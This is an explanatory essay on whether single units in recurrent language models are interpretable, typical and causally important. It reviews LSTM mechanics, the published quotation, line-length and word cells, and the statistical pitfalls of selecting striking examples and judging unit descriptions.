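# How common, representative and causally important are interpretable units in recurrent networks?

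## Recurrent networks, their units, and three questions about them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Such networks were a leading tool for language before the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Each number in the state belongs to one unit, also called a neuron or a cell. In 2015 and 2017, researchers reported single units in recurrent language models that seemed to track one simple property of the text, such as whether a quotation was open, the position in the current line, or whether a product review was favourable. A unit is interpretable if a person can describe its activity by one such property. These findings leave three separate questions: how common interpretable units are, whether the reported ones are typical, and whether the networks depend on them.

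### Reading one character at a time

A recurrent language model takes in text as a stream of characters or words and, after each one, gives a probability for every possible successor. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained the procedure with a vocabulary of four letters, h, e, l and o, and the training text "hello". The letter h enters as a vector x_t with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere. The network multiplies this vector by one matrix of learned weights and its previous state by another, adds the two results, and passes each coordinate through tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

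h_t = tanh(W_hh h_(t−1) + W_xh x_t)

A third matrix turns the new state into one score per letter. In Karpathy's illustration, the scores after the first h are 1.0 for h, 2.2 for e, −3.0 for l and 4.1 for o. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, giving o a probability of about 84 percent and e, the correct next letter, about 13 percent. Training adjusts every weight slightly to make e more likely, and repeats this across the text until the predictions stop improving.

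In the same word, the first l is followed by another l and the second by o. The input is identical both times, so the network needs its state to distinguish the two cases.

### The LSTM cell

Simple networks of this kind are hard to train over long stretches of text, because the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a store to each unit. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give its update in the form most later work uses:

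c_t = f ⊙ c_(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The cell state c_t holds the values the cells store, and the hidden state h_t is the version of those values passed to the rest of the network. At every step the network computes i, f, o and g from the current input and the previous hidden state, each with its own learned weights. The gates i, f and o pass through a sigmoid function, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and g passes through tanh. A forget gate f near 1 keeps the old value, and one near 0 erases it. The input gate i controls how much of the new value g is added to the cell state, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. Because the new values are added to the cell state, the training signal can travel back through a cell for many steps without fading, as long as the forget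 gate stays near 1.

A layer holds many such cells side by side. The one-layer LSTMs that Karpathy and his co-authors trained had between 64 and 512 cells, and the largest had about 1.3 million weights.

### A quotation cell by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing weights for a cell that tracks quotations is "a simple exercise". One solution, for text with distinct opening and closing marks, gives the forget gate a weighted sum of 10 on ordinary characters and −10 on either quotation mark. The input gate gets a sum of 10 on the opening mark and −10 on everything else. The value of g is close to 1 on the opening mark and 0 otherwise, and the output gate stays open throughout. After rounding, the cell behaves as follows on a short stretch of text.

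| Character | f | i | g | c_t | h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| “ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| ” | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value 0.76 is tanh(1). The rounding leaves out leakage, which matters in practice. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so the cell loses some of its value at each step. With a sum of 10, the forget gate is 0.99995 and the cell still holds 99 percent of its value after 230 characters. With a sum of 5, the gate is 0.993 and only 21 percent remains after the same number of characters. With the gate at 0.9, half a percent remains after 50 characters. A cell that tracks long quotations therefore needs a forget gate very close to 1.

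Program code usually has the same mark at both ends of a string, so the current character alone doesn't show whether a string is starting or ending. Letting the input gate also depend on the cell's previous output, h_(t−1), solves this. The gate's sum can be −10, plus 20 if the character is a quotation mark, minus 30 times h_(t−1). At the first mark, h_(t−1) is 0, so the sum is 10 and the cell switches on. At the second mark, h_(t−1) is 0.76, so the sum is about −13, and nothing new enters while the forget gate clears the old value.

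On small artificial tasks, training finds weights close to those a person could write by hand, though it may not do so in general. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to predict which brackets could come next in balanced strings. A network with a single hidden unit learned the task for one kind of bracket by counting up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. For six interleaved kinds of bracket they used eight units, and in the network they plotted, six of the eight each tracked the depth of a different kind. But this task requires little besides six independent counts, and the network had only two more units than counts. A model of English prose or the Linux source code has far more to keep track of, and whether it also has cells dedicated to quotations or line length has to be tested in trained models on real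 text.

### Why one coordinate might carry meaning

A prior question is whether single coordinates are worth looking at. If the network had only matrices, with no tanh or gates, one could rotate the state vector by any amount, adjust the weights before and after to undo the rotation, and get a network with different coordinates but exactly the same outputs. Nothing in its behaviour would favour one set of coordinates over another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a non-privileged basis and give word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, as an example. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture, typically an activation function, treats the coordinate directions differently from all others.

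With tanh, a rotation of the state no longer cancels. For example, applying tanh to the state (2, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.68, 0.68), while rotating first and then applying tanh gives (0.89, 0.89). Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that, for simple recurrent networks with an activation function like tanh and all but exceptional choices of weights, two networks with identical input-output behaviour can differ only in the order of their units and the signs of the units' values. A network with three units therefore has 48 equivalent versions. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) explains that the order of the cells in an LSTM is also arbitrary, provided one reorders the weights of all four gates together.

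The gates supply a more practical reason. Let q be 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside, and let p be the position in the line, currently 0.5. If one cell stores q and another stores p, the network can clear q at the closing mark by setting the first cell's forget gate to zero, which leaves p unchanged. Suppose instead that the cells store the mixtures q + p and q − p, which are 1.5 and 0.5. Clearing q then means changing them to 0.5 and −0.5. A forget gate can't do this, because multiplying 0.5 by a number between 0 and 1 never makes it negative. The network can instead add −1 to both cells through i and g, but this clears q completely only if its stored value was exactly 1. Any error remains, whereas a forget gate at zero removes whatever value was stored.

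So separate cells make some operations easier, but mixtures remain possible. Computing the scores for the next character doesn't favor separate cells, because an ordinary matrix computes them from h_t and can read a mixture as easily as a single cell. Elhage and colleagues state that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the choice of basis matters in trained networks but that no unique basis is necessary for the same accuracy.

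The strongest recent case for single coordinates is *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026). It proves that if two networks solve the same task and their activations match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the individual units in the earlier layer must match one to one. Here d is the width of that layer and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units it needs to solve the task. The fraction approaches 1 when the task is hard and the layer has no units to spare, but it is about a fifth for a layer of 512 units and a task that needs 100. A unit can also recur in two networks without being one that anybody can describe.

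### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Three units are enough to show the alternatives. Suppose the network tracks whether a quotation is open and whether a bracket is open.

| Code | Quotation only | Bracket only | Both | Formula that recovers "quotation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | u1 |
| Sparse | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | u1 + u2 |
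| Distributed | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) | (0, 1, 1) | (2·u1 + 2·u2 + u3) / 3 |

In the local code, one unit carries the property. In the sparse code, a few units carry it, here two of the three. In the distributed code, the property is a pattern over all the units. The information is the same in every row, and the formula in the last column gives exactly 1 when a quotation is open and 0 when it is not. But a person who watched only unit 1 would see something different in each code. In the local code, the unit looks like a quotation detector. In the sparse code, it is active for both quotations and brackets, so it looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. In the distributed code, it is positive in a quotation, negative in a bracket and zero when both are open, and the observer would probably give up trying to interpret it.

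Usage of these words varies. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) borrows examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe and sets aside rotated codes like the one in the bottom row as a trivial kind of distribution, because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. This is reasonable for studying the whole layer, but rotation matters a great deal to anyone who inspects units one by one. Olah is mainly interested in superposition, in which a code holds more properties than there are units.

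### Counting, reading and using

Three questions about units are easy to confuse. The first is what share of a network's units are interpretable. This base rate depends on the criterion for interpretability, and it can't be estimated from a few striking examples.

Another is whether a property can be read from a unit, and there are two common ways of putting a number on that. Selectivity is how much more strongly the unit responds to one class of input than to others, for instance its mean value inside quotations minus its mean value outside. Decodability is how well a separately trained classifier, or probe, can recover the property from the unit. These usually go together but can part company. A unit that stands at 0.8 in half of all quotations, at −0.8 in the other half and at 0 elsewhere has a mean difference of zero, yet a classifier that looks only at the size of the value reads it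 perfectly. (Some work on probes uses "selectivity" for something else, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones.)

The remaining question is whether the network uses the unit. A unit's causal importance is how much the network's output changes when an experimenter alters the unit. In ablation, the experimenter fixes the unit's activity, usually at zero, and measures the change in performance. In clamping, the experimenter holds the unit at a chosen value and observes how the output changes. In an LSTM, the experimenter must also choose whether to alter the cell state or the hidden state, since zeroing the hidden value at one step leaves the stored cell value intact for the next.

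A unit can be readable and have no causal importance. Suppose the toy quotation cell has two copies, A and B. The score for a closing quotation mark is −6 + 5·h_A + 0·h_B, the combined score for every other character is 0, and B has no influence on any gate or later layer. The closing mark then has a probability of about 10 percent inside a quotation and about 0.25 percent outside it. The two cells are equally selective and equally decodable, but ablating B inside a quotation leaves the probability at 10 percent, while ablating A lowers it to 0.25 percent. Clamping A at 0.76 outside a quotation makes the closing mark forty times more likely. Conversely, every unit in the distributed code above may be indispensable even though none has a simple description.

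Real networks can encode information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTM sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on the encoder's last hidden state still recovered tense with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 80 percent for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. In an artificial version of the task, they inserted the letter c at random into strings in which only the first letter mattered, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. These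 experiments, which probed whole sentence vectors, show that the task did not require the property, but showing that the encoder did not use it would require an intervention.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) intervened on chosen sets of units, though in multilingual transformers, mainly M-BERT. They ranked the 768 units of a layer by relevance to grammatical properties such as number and tense, using two methods based on probes and one that compared mean values. Then they altered the top-ranked units and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The units that carried a property overlapped with the units the model used for it, but the two sets were not the same. Comparing means did not excel at selecting units from which a probe could read the property, but it was better than either probe-based method at finding units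 whose alteration changed the model's predictions.

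## The famous cells and how they were found

An LSTM can contain a quotation cell if its weights are written by hand. Karpathy and colleagues set out to check whether training on real text also produces such cells, which to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated. There was good reason to think it might not, especially since the training signal in these networks stops after a fixed number of characters. One convincing cell would settle that doubt, however long it took to find. The experiment did not try to measure how common such cells are.

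### War and Peace and the Linux kernel

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* used two texts with very different amounts of structure. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* has 3.3 million characters of almost pure English prose, and the Linux kernel source code has 6.2 million characters of C. The published cells come from the best LSTM for each text. The paper doesn't state how many cells these two networks had, but its largest networks were matched at about 1.3 million weights. This implies roughly 700 cells across three layers for the novel and 600 across two layers for the code.

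To display a cell, they coloured each character of a passage according to tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. The colours therefore show what the cell stores, before the output gate acts on it.

On the text of *War and Peace*, one cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Another was on inside quotations. On the Linux code, one cell was on inside the parentheses that follow an "if", another was on inside strings and comments, and a third became more active as indentation deepened.

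The quotation cell also worked over a longer distance than the training procedure seemed to allow. The network was trained on pieces of text 100 characters long. In this kind of training, the state carries over from one piece to the next, but the signal that corrects the weights does not. An error at a closing quotation mark therefore can't directly change how the network handled an opening mark more than 100 characters earlier. Yet in the passage the authors displayed, the cell tracked a quotation of about 230 characters. They hypothesise that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

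This is plausible, because nothing in a cell like the hand-built one measures how long a quotation has been open. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of a network that sees only the last character. Later, they most resembled those of networks that see the last two, three and four characters. This fits a progression from short patterns to long ones, though four characters is far fewer than 100.

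The LSTM's predictions, compared with those of a 20-gram model, gave separate evidence that something in its state tracks structure. The 20-gram model predicts each character from the 20 before it. In *War and Peace* a newline comes about every 70 characters, too far apart for the 20-gram model to count, and the LSTM gave newlines clearly higher probabilities. On the Linux code, the LSTM had a large advantage on brackets and whitespace. For closing braces, its advantage grew until the matching opening brace was about 60 characters back and then slowly shrank, so the LSTM tracked this kind of structure less well at longer distances.

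The line-length cell may be well tuned for predicting newlines, as the paper suggests, but the comparison tests the network as a whole. The network would have the same advantage if the position in the line were spread over fifty cells and the cell in the figure played no part in the prediction.

### What the blog post says about the choice

Karpathy's blog post of May 2015 gives more detail on how he chose his examples. The first set comes from another network, which he trained on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text. The passages come from the held-out validation set, and here the colours show the hidden state. One neuron was active inside web addresses, and another inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link. A third changed roughly linearly from the start of such a link to its end. The fourth turned off sharply after the first w of "www".

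Karpathy introduced these four neurons as ones he "found and thought were interesting or interpretable (many also aren't)". Earlier in the same paragraph, he had described the colouring as showing "a randomly chosen neuron", which can't be true of neurons he picked for their interest. He hedged his readings of them with "likely" and "perhaps". For instance, the link neuron turns on only after the second bracket, and he supposed that a different neuron counts the brackets. If so, even a neuron with a clean description depends on others for part of its function. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is a "largely distributed representation".

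The post then shows passages coloured by single cells, like those in the paper, and says that about 5 percent of cells are interpretable. The caption of the paper's figure mentions only cells with interpretable activations, but the blog also includes one that is not interpretable. SuperDataScience's *LSTM Practical Intuition*, a commercial teaching text that walks through the blog's images, describes it as a cell whose function nobody can really understand.

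CS231n's *RNNs & LSTMs*, notes on a Stanford lecture from early 2016, records a question about how to work out what a cell responds to. The answer was that one goes through the cells by hand, and that most of them look random.

Karpathy's claim that a cell had become a quotation detector "since this helps it better perform the final task" goes beyond the evidence in his post. It implies that the network uses the cell, but he reported no experiment in which he altered it. Knowing whether a quotation is open surely helps to predict the next character, but the network could get this information from other cells, as in the earlier example, where only one of two identical quotation cells affected the output.

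### The word unit

*Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, 2018) describes the search in more detail than the earlier work. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on seven million characters of English Wikipedia. They then fed the training text back through the network and recorded the five positions where each unit's activation was largest in absolute value. About 40 units showed a pattern that looked meaningful to a human reader.

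They described three of "the more interesting" units. One responded to closing punctuation. Another peaked on stems that can take -ion or a variant of it, such as "concentra", "accommoda" and "introdu". The third, which they called the word unit, peaked at the ends of words, including words inside longer ones, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". It therefore marked some boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

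Besides looking at examples, they tested whether the word unit, which peaks at the ends of words, was simply predicting a space. If it were, its activation should rise and fall with the probability the network gives to a space, but the correlation over the whole training text was only 0.08. The unit also did not peak after a closing bracket, where a space is likely. They concluded that it more plausibly signals the end of a familiar string of letters. Neither Karpathy's post nor the 2015 paper includes a comparable test of competing descriptions for a single cell.

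They also trained a second network to divide words into morphemes, using the language model's LSTM as its fixed first stage. Its score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 68.9 for boundaries where a word could also end, as in drink+ing, and only 27.6 for other boundaries, as in dis+like. It split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". These results suggest that the language model identifies morphemes mainly by their resemblance to words, which is consistent with the behaviour of the word unit. But the second network took all 256 units as input, so its scores don't show that the information was in the word unit, or that the language model used that unit.

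Kementchedjhieva and Lopez warned that other character models may not have a single word unit, since even a different random starting point can change how a network processes its input. They called for tests of how reliable the finding is.

### A tool for the search

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive program for this kind of exploration. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the program lists the units that stay above the threshold throughout. The user can also require that the units be below the threshold just before or just after the marked text. With the phrase "a little prince", raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 shortens the list, and adding both requirements shortens it further. The program then searches the data for other stretches in which many of the same units stay on, and displays the 50 best matches. If the matches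 have something in common with the original phrase, the user has a hypothesis about what the units track.

In a two-layer word model trained on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, the authors selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", and every match they found was another noun phrase. To check this outside the program, they recorded which units stayed on during each noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, then reduced these patterns to two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase fell mostly into separate regions. The combination of active units shows the difference between them, and the authors didn't tie it to any single unit.

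They explored models of words, characters, translation and DNA, among others, and found that single units were rarely interpretable in text and biological data. The exceptions involved quotations, brackets and commas, much like Karpathy's well-known examples. Single units were much easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. The researchers attributed this to the music's more regular long-term structure. If they are right, the choice of text also matters, and interpretable units should be easier to find with Linux source code because it is strictly nested.

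Strobelt and colleagues also state that the program "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis and can only supply clues for further analysis.

### What the cases establish

In all four cases the authors themselves judged which units were interpretable. The cases differ in how much they disclose about the search.

| Source | Units in the network | Units inspected | Criterion | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
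| Karpathy and colleagues | About 700 and 600, inferred from the number of weights | Not stated | The colours in a passage fit a simple description | Not stated whether it was held out |
| Karpathy, Wikipedia network | Not stated | Not stated | "Interesting or interpretable" | Held out from training |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | 256 | All 256 | The five strongest contexts look meaningful | Training text |
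| Strobelt and colleagues, newspaper model | Two layers of 650 | Not stated | Passages that activate the same units have something in common | Same corpus as in training |

A case report of this kind can prove that interpretable cells exist, and the 2015 examples are convincing because a cell is unlikely to stay on through 230 characters of quotation by accident. But the authors gave no error rate for their claim that the cells track quotations and comments "reliably". They had about 300,000 characters of test text for each model, and a short script could have marked each character as inside or outside a quotation and counted how often the cell's activation matched.

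Only Kementchedjhieva and Lopez report both the number of interpretable units and the total, about 40 of 256, or 16 percent. Their criterion is lenient because they judged each unit by its behavior at only five positions out of more than six million.

The cases also don't show that each cell tracks only one property, or that only one cell tracks each property. The Linux cell that is on inside both strings and comments might track one property, text that the compiler doesn't treat as code, or two separate ones. The researchers didn't check whether other cells also tracked quotations or position in the line. Nobody ablated or clamped any of these units, so we can't tell from these cases whether the networks used them.

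### How later work cited the cells

The cells became standard teaching material, but some courses kept more of the caveats than others. Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a lecture at Saarland University, reused Karpathy's slides under the heading "Hunting interpretable cells". The series names five cells and ends with a sixth, labelled "something interesting cell (not quite sure what)". The Stanford course slides by Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025), also called *Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the heading "Searching for interpretable cells". They show one unlabelled passage and then the same five named cells, but don't mention how many other cells could not be described. A course at Georgia Tech also used Stanford's version. Both headings indicate that someone had to search for the cells, and lecturers may add the other caveats aloud.

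SuperDataScience kept the caveat about frequency, telling its students that about 95 percent of cells are unreadable. But it also said that the network "assigns one of its hidden states" to keep track of nesting depth, which suggests that a single cell does this alone, and nothing in the 2015 paper supports that.

Research papers vary in the same way. Strobelt and colleagues wrote carefully that "selected cells" can model clear events. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) added that most cells are harder to interpret, but it misreported position in the line as position in the sentence, which is a more linguistic property. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) stated without qualification, in its survey of earlier work, that visualisation "identifies interpretable cells" that detect syntax and semantics.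 It cited both the 2015 paper and Strobelt and colleagues, although the latter had found such cells to be rare in text.

Within a year after the word unit was first reported, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) described it as a recent finding that a character-level network tracks morpheme boundaries in a single cell, but left out the original authors' doubts about the unit's reliability. The 2019 paper also noted that earlier attempts to assign functions to particular cells had often relied on visualisation. Its authors knew of no other study that had systematically worked out how a network's cells process a linguistic phenomenon.

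## How choosing striking examples misleads

A published picture of a quotation cell results from several reasonable choices, each of which distorts something different. Researchers picked the cell out of hundreds, settled on a description after looking at its activity, chose a passage to print, and decided the result was worth publishing.

Showing only striking cells distorts readers' impression of how common such cells are. Karpathy estimates that about 5 percent of cells are interpretable, which would be about 35 in a network of 700. A figure that shows five of them may be accurate about those five, but readers can't learn anything from it about the other 695. The five are also likely to look more interpretable than they are. Any measure of how well a unit follows a property includes some noise, and noise has usually raised the highest scores, so they tend to drop when measured again. *Ten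 common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a related effect in biological neurons. A treatment leaves the average firing rate unchanged, but when researchers split the neurons by their initial activity, the quiet ones seem to speed up and the active ones seem to slow down.

Choosing a description of a unit after seeing its activity exaggerates how well the description fits. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, for example, looked for a pattern in the five positions where each of their 256 units was most active. Suppose that these positions were random and that one position in five has some property. The probability that all five of a unit's positions have it is 1 in 3,125, so a match anywhere among the 256 units is unlikely. But a reader who would accept any of 100 such properties should expect about eight matches. The one-in-five rate and the 100 properties are invented, so this doesn't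 imply that eight of the 40 patterns they found were accidents. Nobody writes down in advance which properties they would accept, so nobody can work out how many matches to expect by chance.

Choosing which passage to print hides a cell's errors. If a cell gets 70 percent of quotations right, it gets all three right in about a third of the passages that contain three. Anyone who looks through ten such passages will almost certainly find a flawless one. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment", the 2017 paper that reported the sentiment neuron, likewise illustrated it with high-contrast reviews.

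Publishing only successes distorts the literature. If twenty groups each search a network that has no quotation cell, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly finding one, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group reports such a cell. The others probably publish nothing. A single group can produce the same effect by training many networks and showing only the one with the clearest units.

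### The largest chance correlation

A unit can correlate with a concept by chance. Suppose a concept is present in some of T independent passages and absent from others, and none of N units has anything to do with it. In a finite sample, each unit's correlation r with the concept will still vary around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, which is 0.14 for 50 passages. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of a relationship if someone had picked the unit in advance, but much weaker evidence if the unit is the best of thousands.

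For any positive number λ,

exp(λ·E[max r]) ≤ E[exp(λ·max r)] ≤ N·E[exp(λr)] ≈ N·exp(λ²/2T)

Here E means the average over many repetitions. The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive numbers is never more than their sum. The last step treats r as normally distributed. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max r] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2T

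The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2T ln N), so the average largest correlation is at most about √(2 ln N / T). For N = 4,096 units and T = 50 passages, this bound is 0.58.

The actual maximum is usually somewhat lower than the bound. For normally distributed data, *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the squared chance correlation over n observations as a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. If the units are independent, the median largest correlation is then about 0.49. Trying 100 unrelated concepts raises the bound as much as multiplying the number of units by 100.

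| Units | Concepts tried | Independent passages | Upper bound on the average | Median largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The number of passages matters far more than the number of units or concepts, because N enters only through its logarithm.

Units in a real network are correlated. The bound still holds, since its derivation doesn't assume independence, but correlated units offer fewer separate chances for a coincidence, so the typical maximum is lower, though perhaps only slightly. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 variables with samples of 50, 100 and 200, once with all the variables independent and once with half of them correlated at 0.8. The distribution of the largest chance correlation did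 not depend very strongly on whether the variables were correlated. They also let the search combine several variables, which raises the chance maximum and so matters to anyone who selects the best few units and trains a probe on them.

Correlated text has the opposite effect, which can be large. Neighbouring characters are nearly always both inside a quotation or both outside it, so a coloured passage of hundreds of characters may provide very little evidence. A long quotation is closer to one observation than to 230. If the unit and the concept each have a correlation of 0.98 between adjacent characters, fading geometrically with distance, then 5,000 consecutive characters are worth only about 100 independent observations, and the bound for 4,096 units rises from 0.06 to 0.41.

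Testing on new passages removes the effect. If someone chooses the best unit and concept on 50 passages and then measures that pair on 50 others, the new correlation is a single draw from the distribution around zero. It exceeds 0.28 in either direction only 5 percent of the time, however many units and concepts were searched. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gave the name "double dipping" to selecting and testing on the same data. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates it with a brain region chosen for its response. Two conditions with no true difference appeared to differ significantly (p < 0.01) in the data used to choose the region. The difference disappeared when the region was chosen using independent data.

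### What chance cannot explain

The same calculation shows why selection can't explain every famous cell. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.9 with being inside a quotation, measured at 2,000 separate places in unseen text. The bound on chance correlations for 4,096 units and 100 concepts is then 0.11, so the match can't be a coincidence. Karpathy and colleagues published no such figure for their quotation cell, but the length of the quotation it tracked also suggests that the match wasn't a coincidence.

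The more serious worry is generalising from the famous cells to the rest of the network. Researchers showed those cells because they were unusually clear, which makes those cells a very poor sample for judging the others, even if every published description is correct.

Descriptions can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. If all the text comes from one source, two properties may occur together throughout it, and fresh passages from that source can't show which one a unit responds to. The source matters for the line-length cell, for example, because a text without regular line breaks would have nothing to reset it.

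### The same unit in different corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) tested how far a unit's apparent meaning depends on the text used to interpret it. The study interpreted each unit from the sentences that activated it most strongly, and compared the results across corpora. BERT is a transformer, so the result doesn't apply directly to recurrent networks, but this was the usual method of interpreting units.

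The apparent meaning of a unit changed with the corpus. A unit could seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex, and a researcher using only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt the simple description.

Both single units and linear combinations of units, which are weighted sums of their activity, produced the illusion. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a special direction for the network.

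Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of common corpora, each of which covers a small fraction of possible sentences. If similar sentences lie close together in activation space, the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to be close to each other, and therefore similar. Which sentences are furthest out depends on the corpus.

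It is unknown how often this would happen with LSTM cells. It is less likely for a cell that switches at every quotation mark than for one known only from its five strongest contexts, because the evidence for the quotation-mark cell includes ordinary passages where the cell is off.

### Newer tests of descriptions

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 concern features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A language model usually describes each feature from text that strongly activates it. These features come from transformers and aren't single units of the original network, but their descriptions are also based on striking examples.

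Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use an imagined unit to show how judging a description only on the strongest examples can mislead. The unit responds only to the pets in a set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three active images, so they get the same perfect score. Only the inactive images distinguish the two descriptions, because "animal" fits those as well. Dividing the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". They also tested 18 measures by randomly removing or adding labels for the concept. Only five reliably detected these changes, and scoring on top examples alone was not one of them.

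Descriptions of individual features can be misleading. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, described as responding to web development instructions. Text written to fit this description didn't activate the feature. A better description was the programming language Dart. The catalogue linked another feature to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that also responded to "cup of poison" and did not respond to "coffee" on its own.

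Top examples can also omit strong triggers. *From Input to Output* (2026) tried candidate words in six short templates. For one feature, the programming keyword "endforeach" was among the two strongest triggers in all six, but none of the catalogue's examples for that feature contained it.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the highest-scoring features stay the same when only the sample of text changes. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models in four ways. On three of the four scores, the ten or twenty best features from one random draw of text overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores were much more stable. This makes a gallery of the most interpretable features less trustworthy than an estimate of the average over a random sample.

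The way examples are selected can also bias the tests of a feature's description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's data for a common test in which a language model reads a description and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Neuronpedia had cut the passages around the feature's peak, which was the central word in 91 percent of the active examples. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the central word was marked was 98 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. When the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random, the rule was still 88 percent accurate.

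The descriptions still contain real information. When another model used them to predict activations on passages cut at random places, the average correlation was 0.33, and it fell to 0.01 after Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. However, a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### The case for starting with striking examples

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) count the 2015 cells and the sentiment neuron among the work that encouraged researchers to rely too much on intuition. They worry that readers will take one picture as representative of the unit, and the unit as representative of the network. They also warn that looking at pictures can lead researchers to cherry-pick without meaning to, and to see what they expect, as in a Rorschach test. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a picture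 feels.

Hypotheses about interpretable units differ in how much a test could reveal. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is weak, because finding such a neuron is little evidence that the network needs it. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating the neuron lowers accuracy. The strongest also predicts which inputs the network will handle worse and includes a rival explanation. For a quotation cell, it might predict that ablation mainly harms the prediction of closing quotation marks, and that if several cells share the information, removing the shared direction will do more harm than removing any one of them.

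The defence of choosing striking examples is that research has to begin somewhere. Olah and Jermyn observe in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. For instance, biological cells were discovered long before anyone used white blood cell counts in cancer research. Similarly, researchers had to see an interpretable unit and have some idea of what to count before they could estimate what share of units are interpretable.

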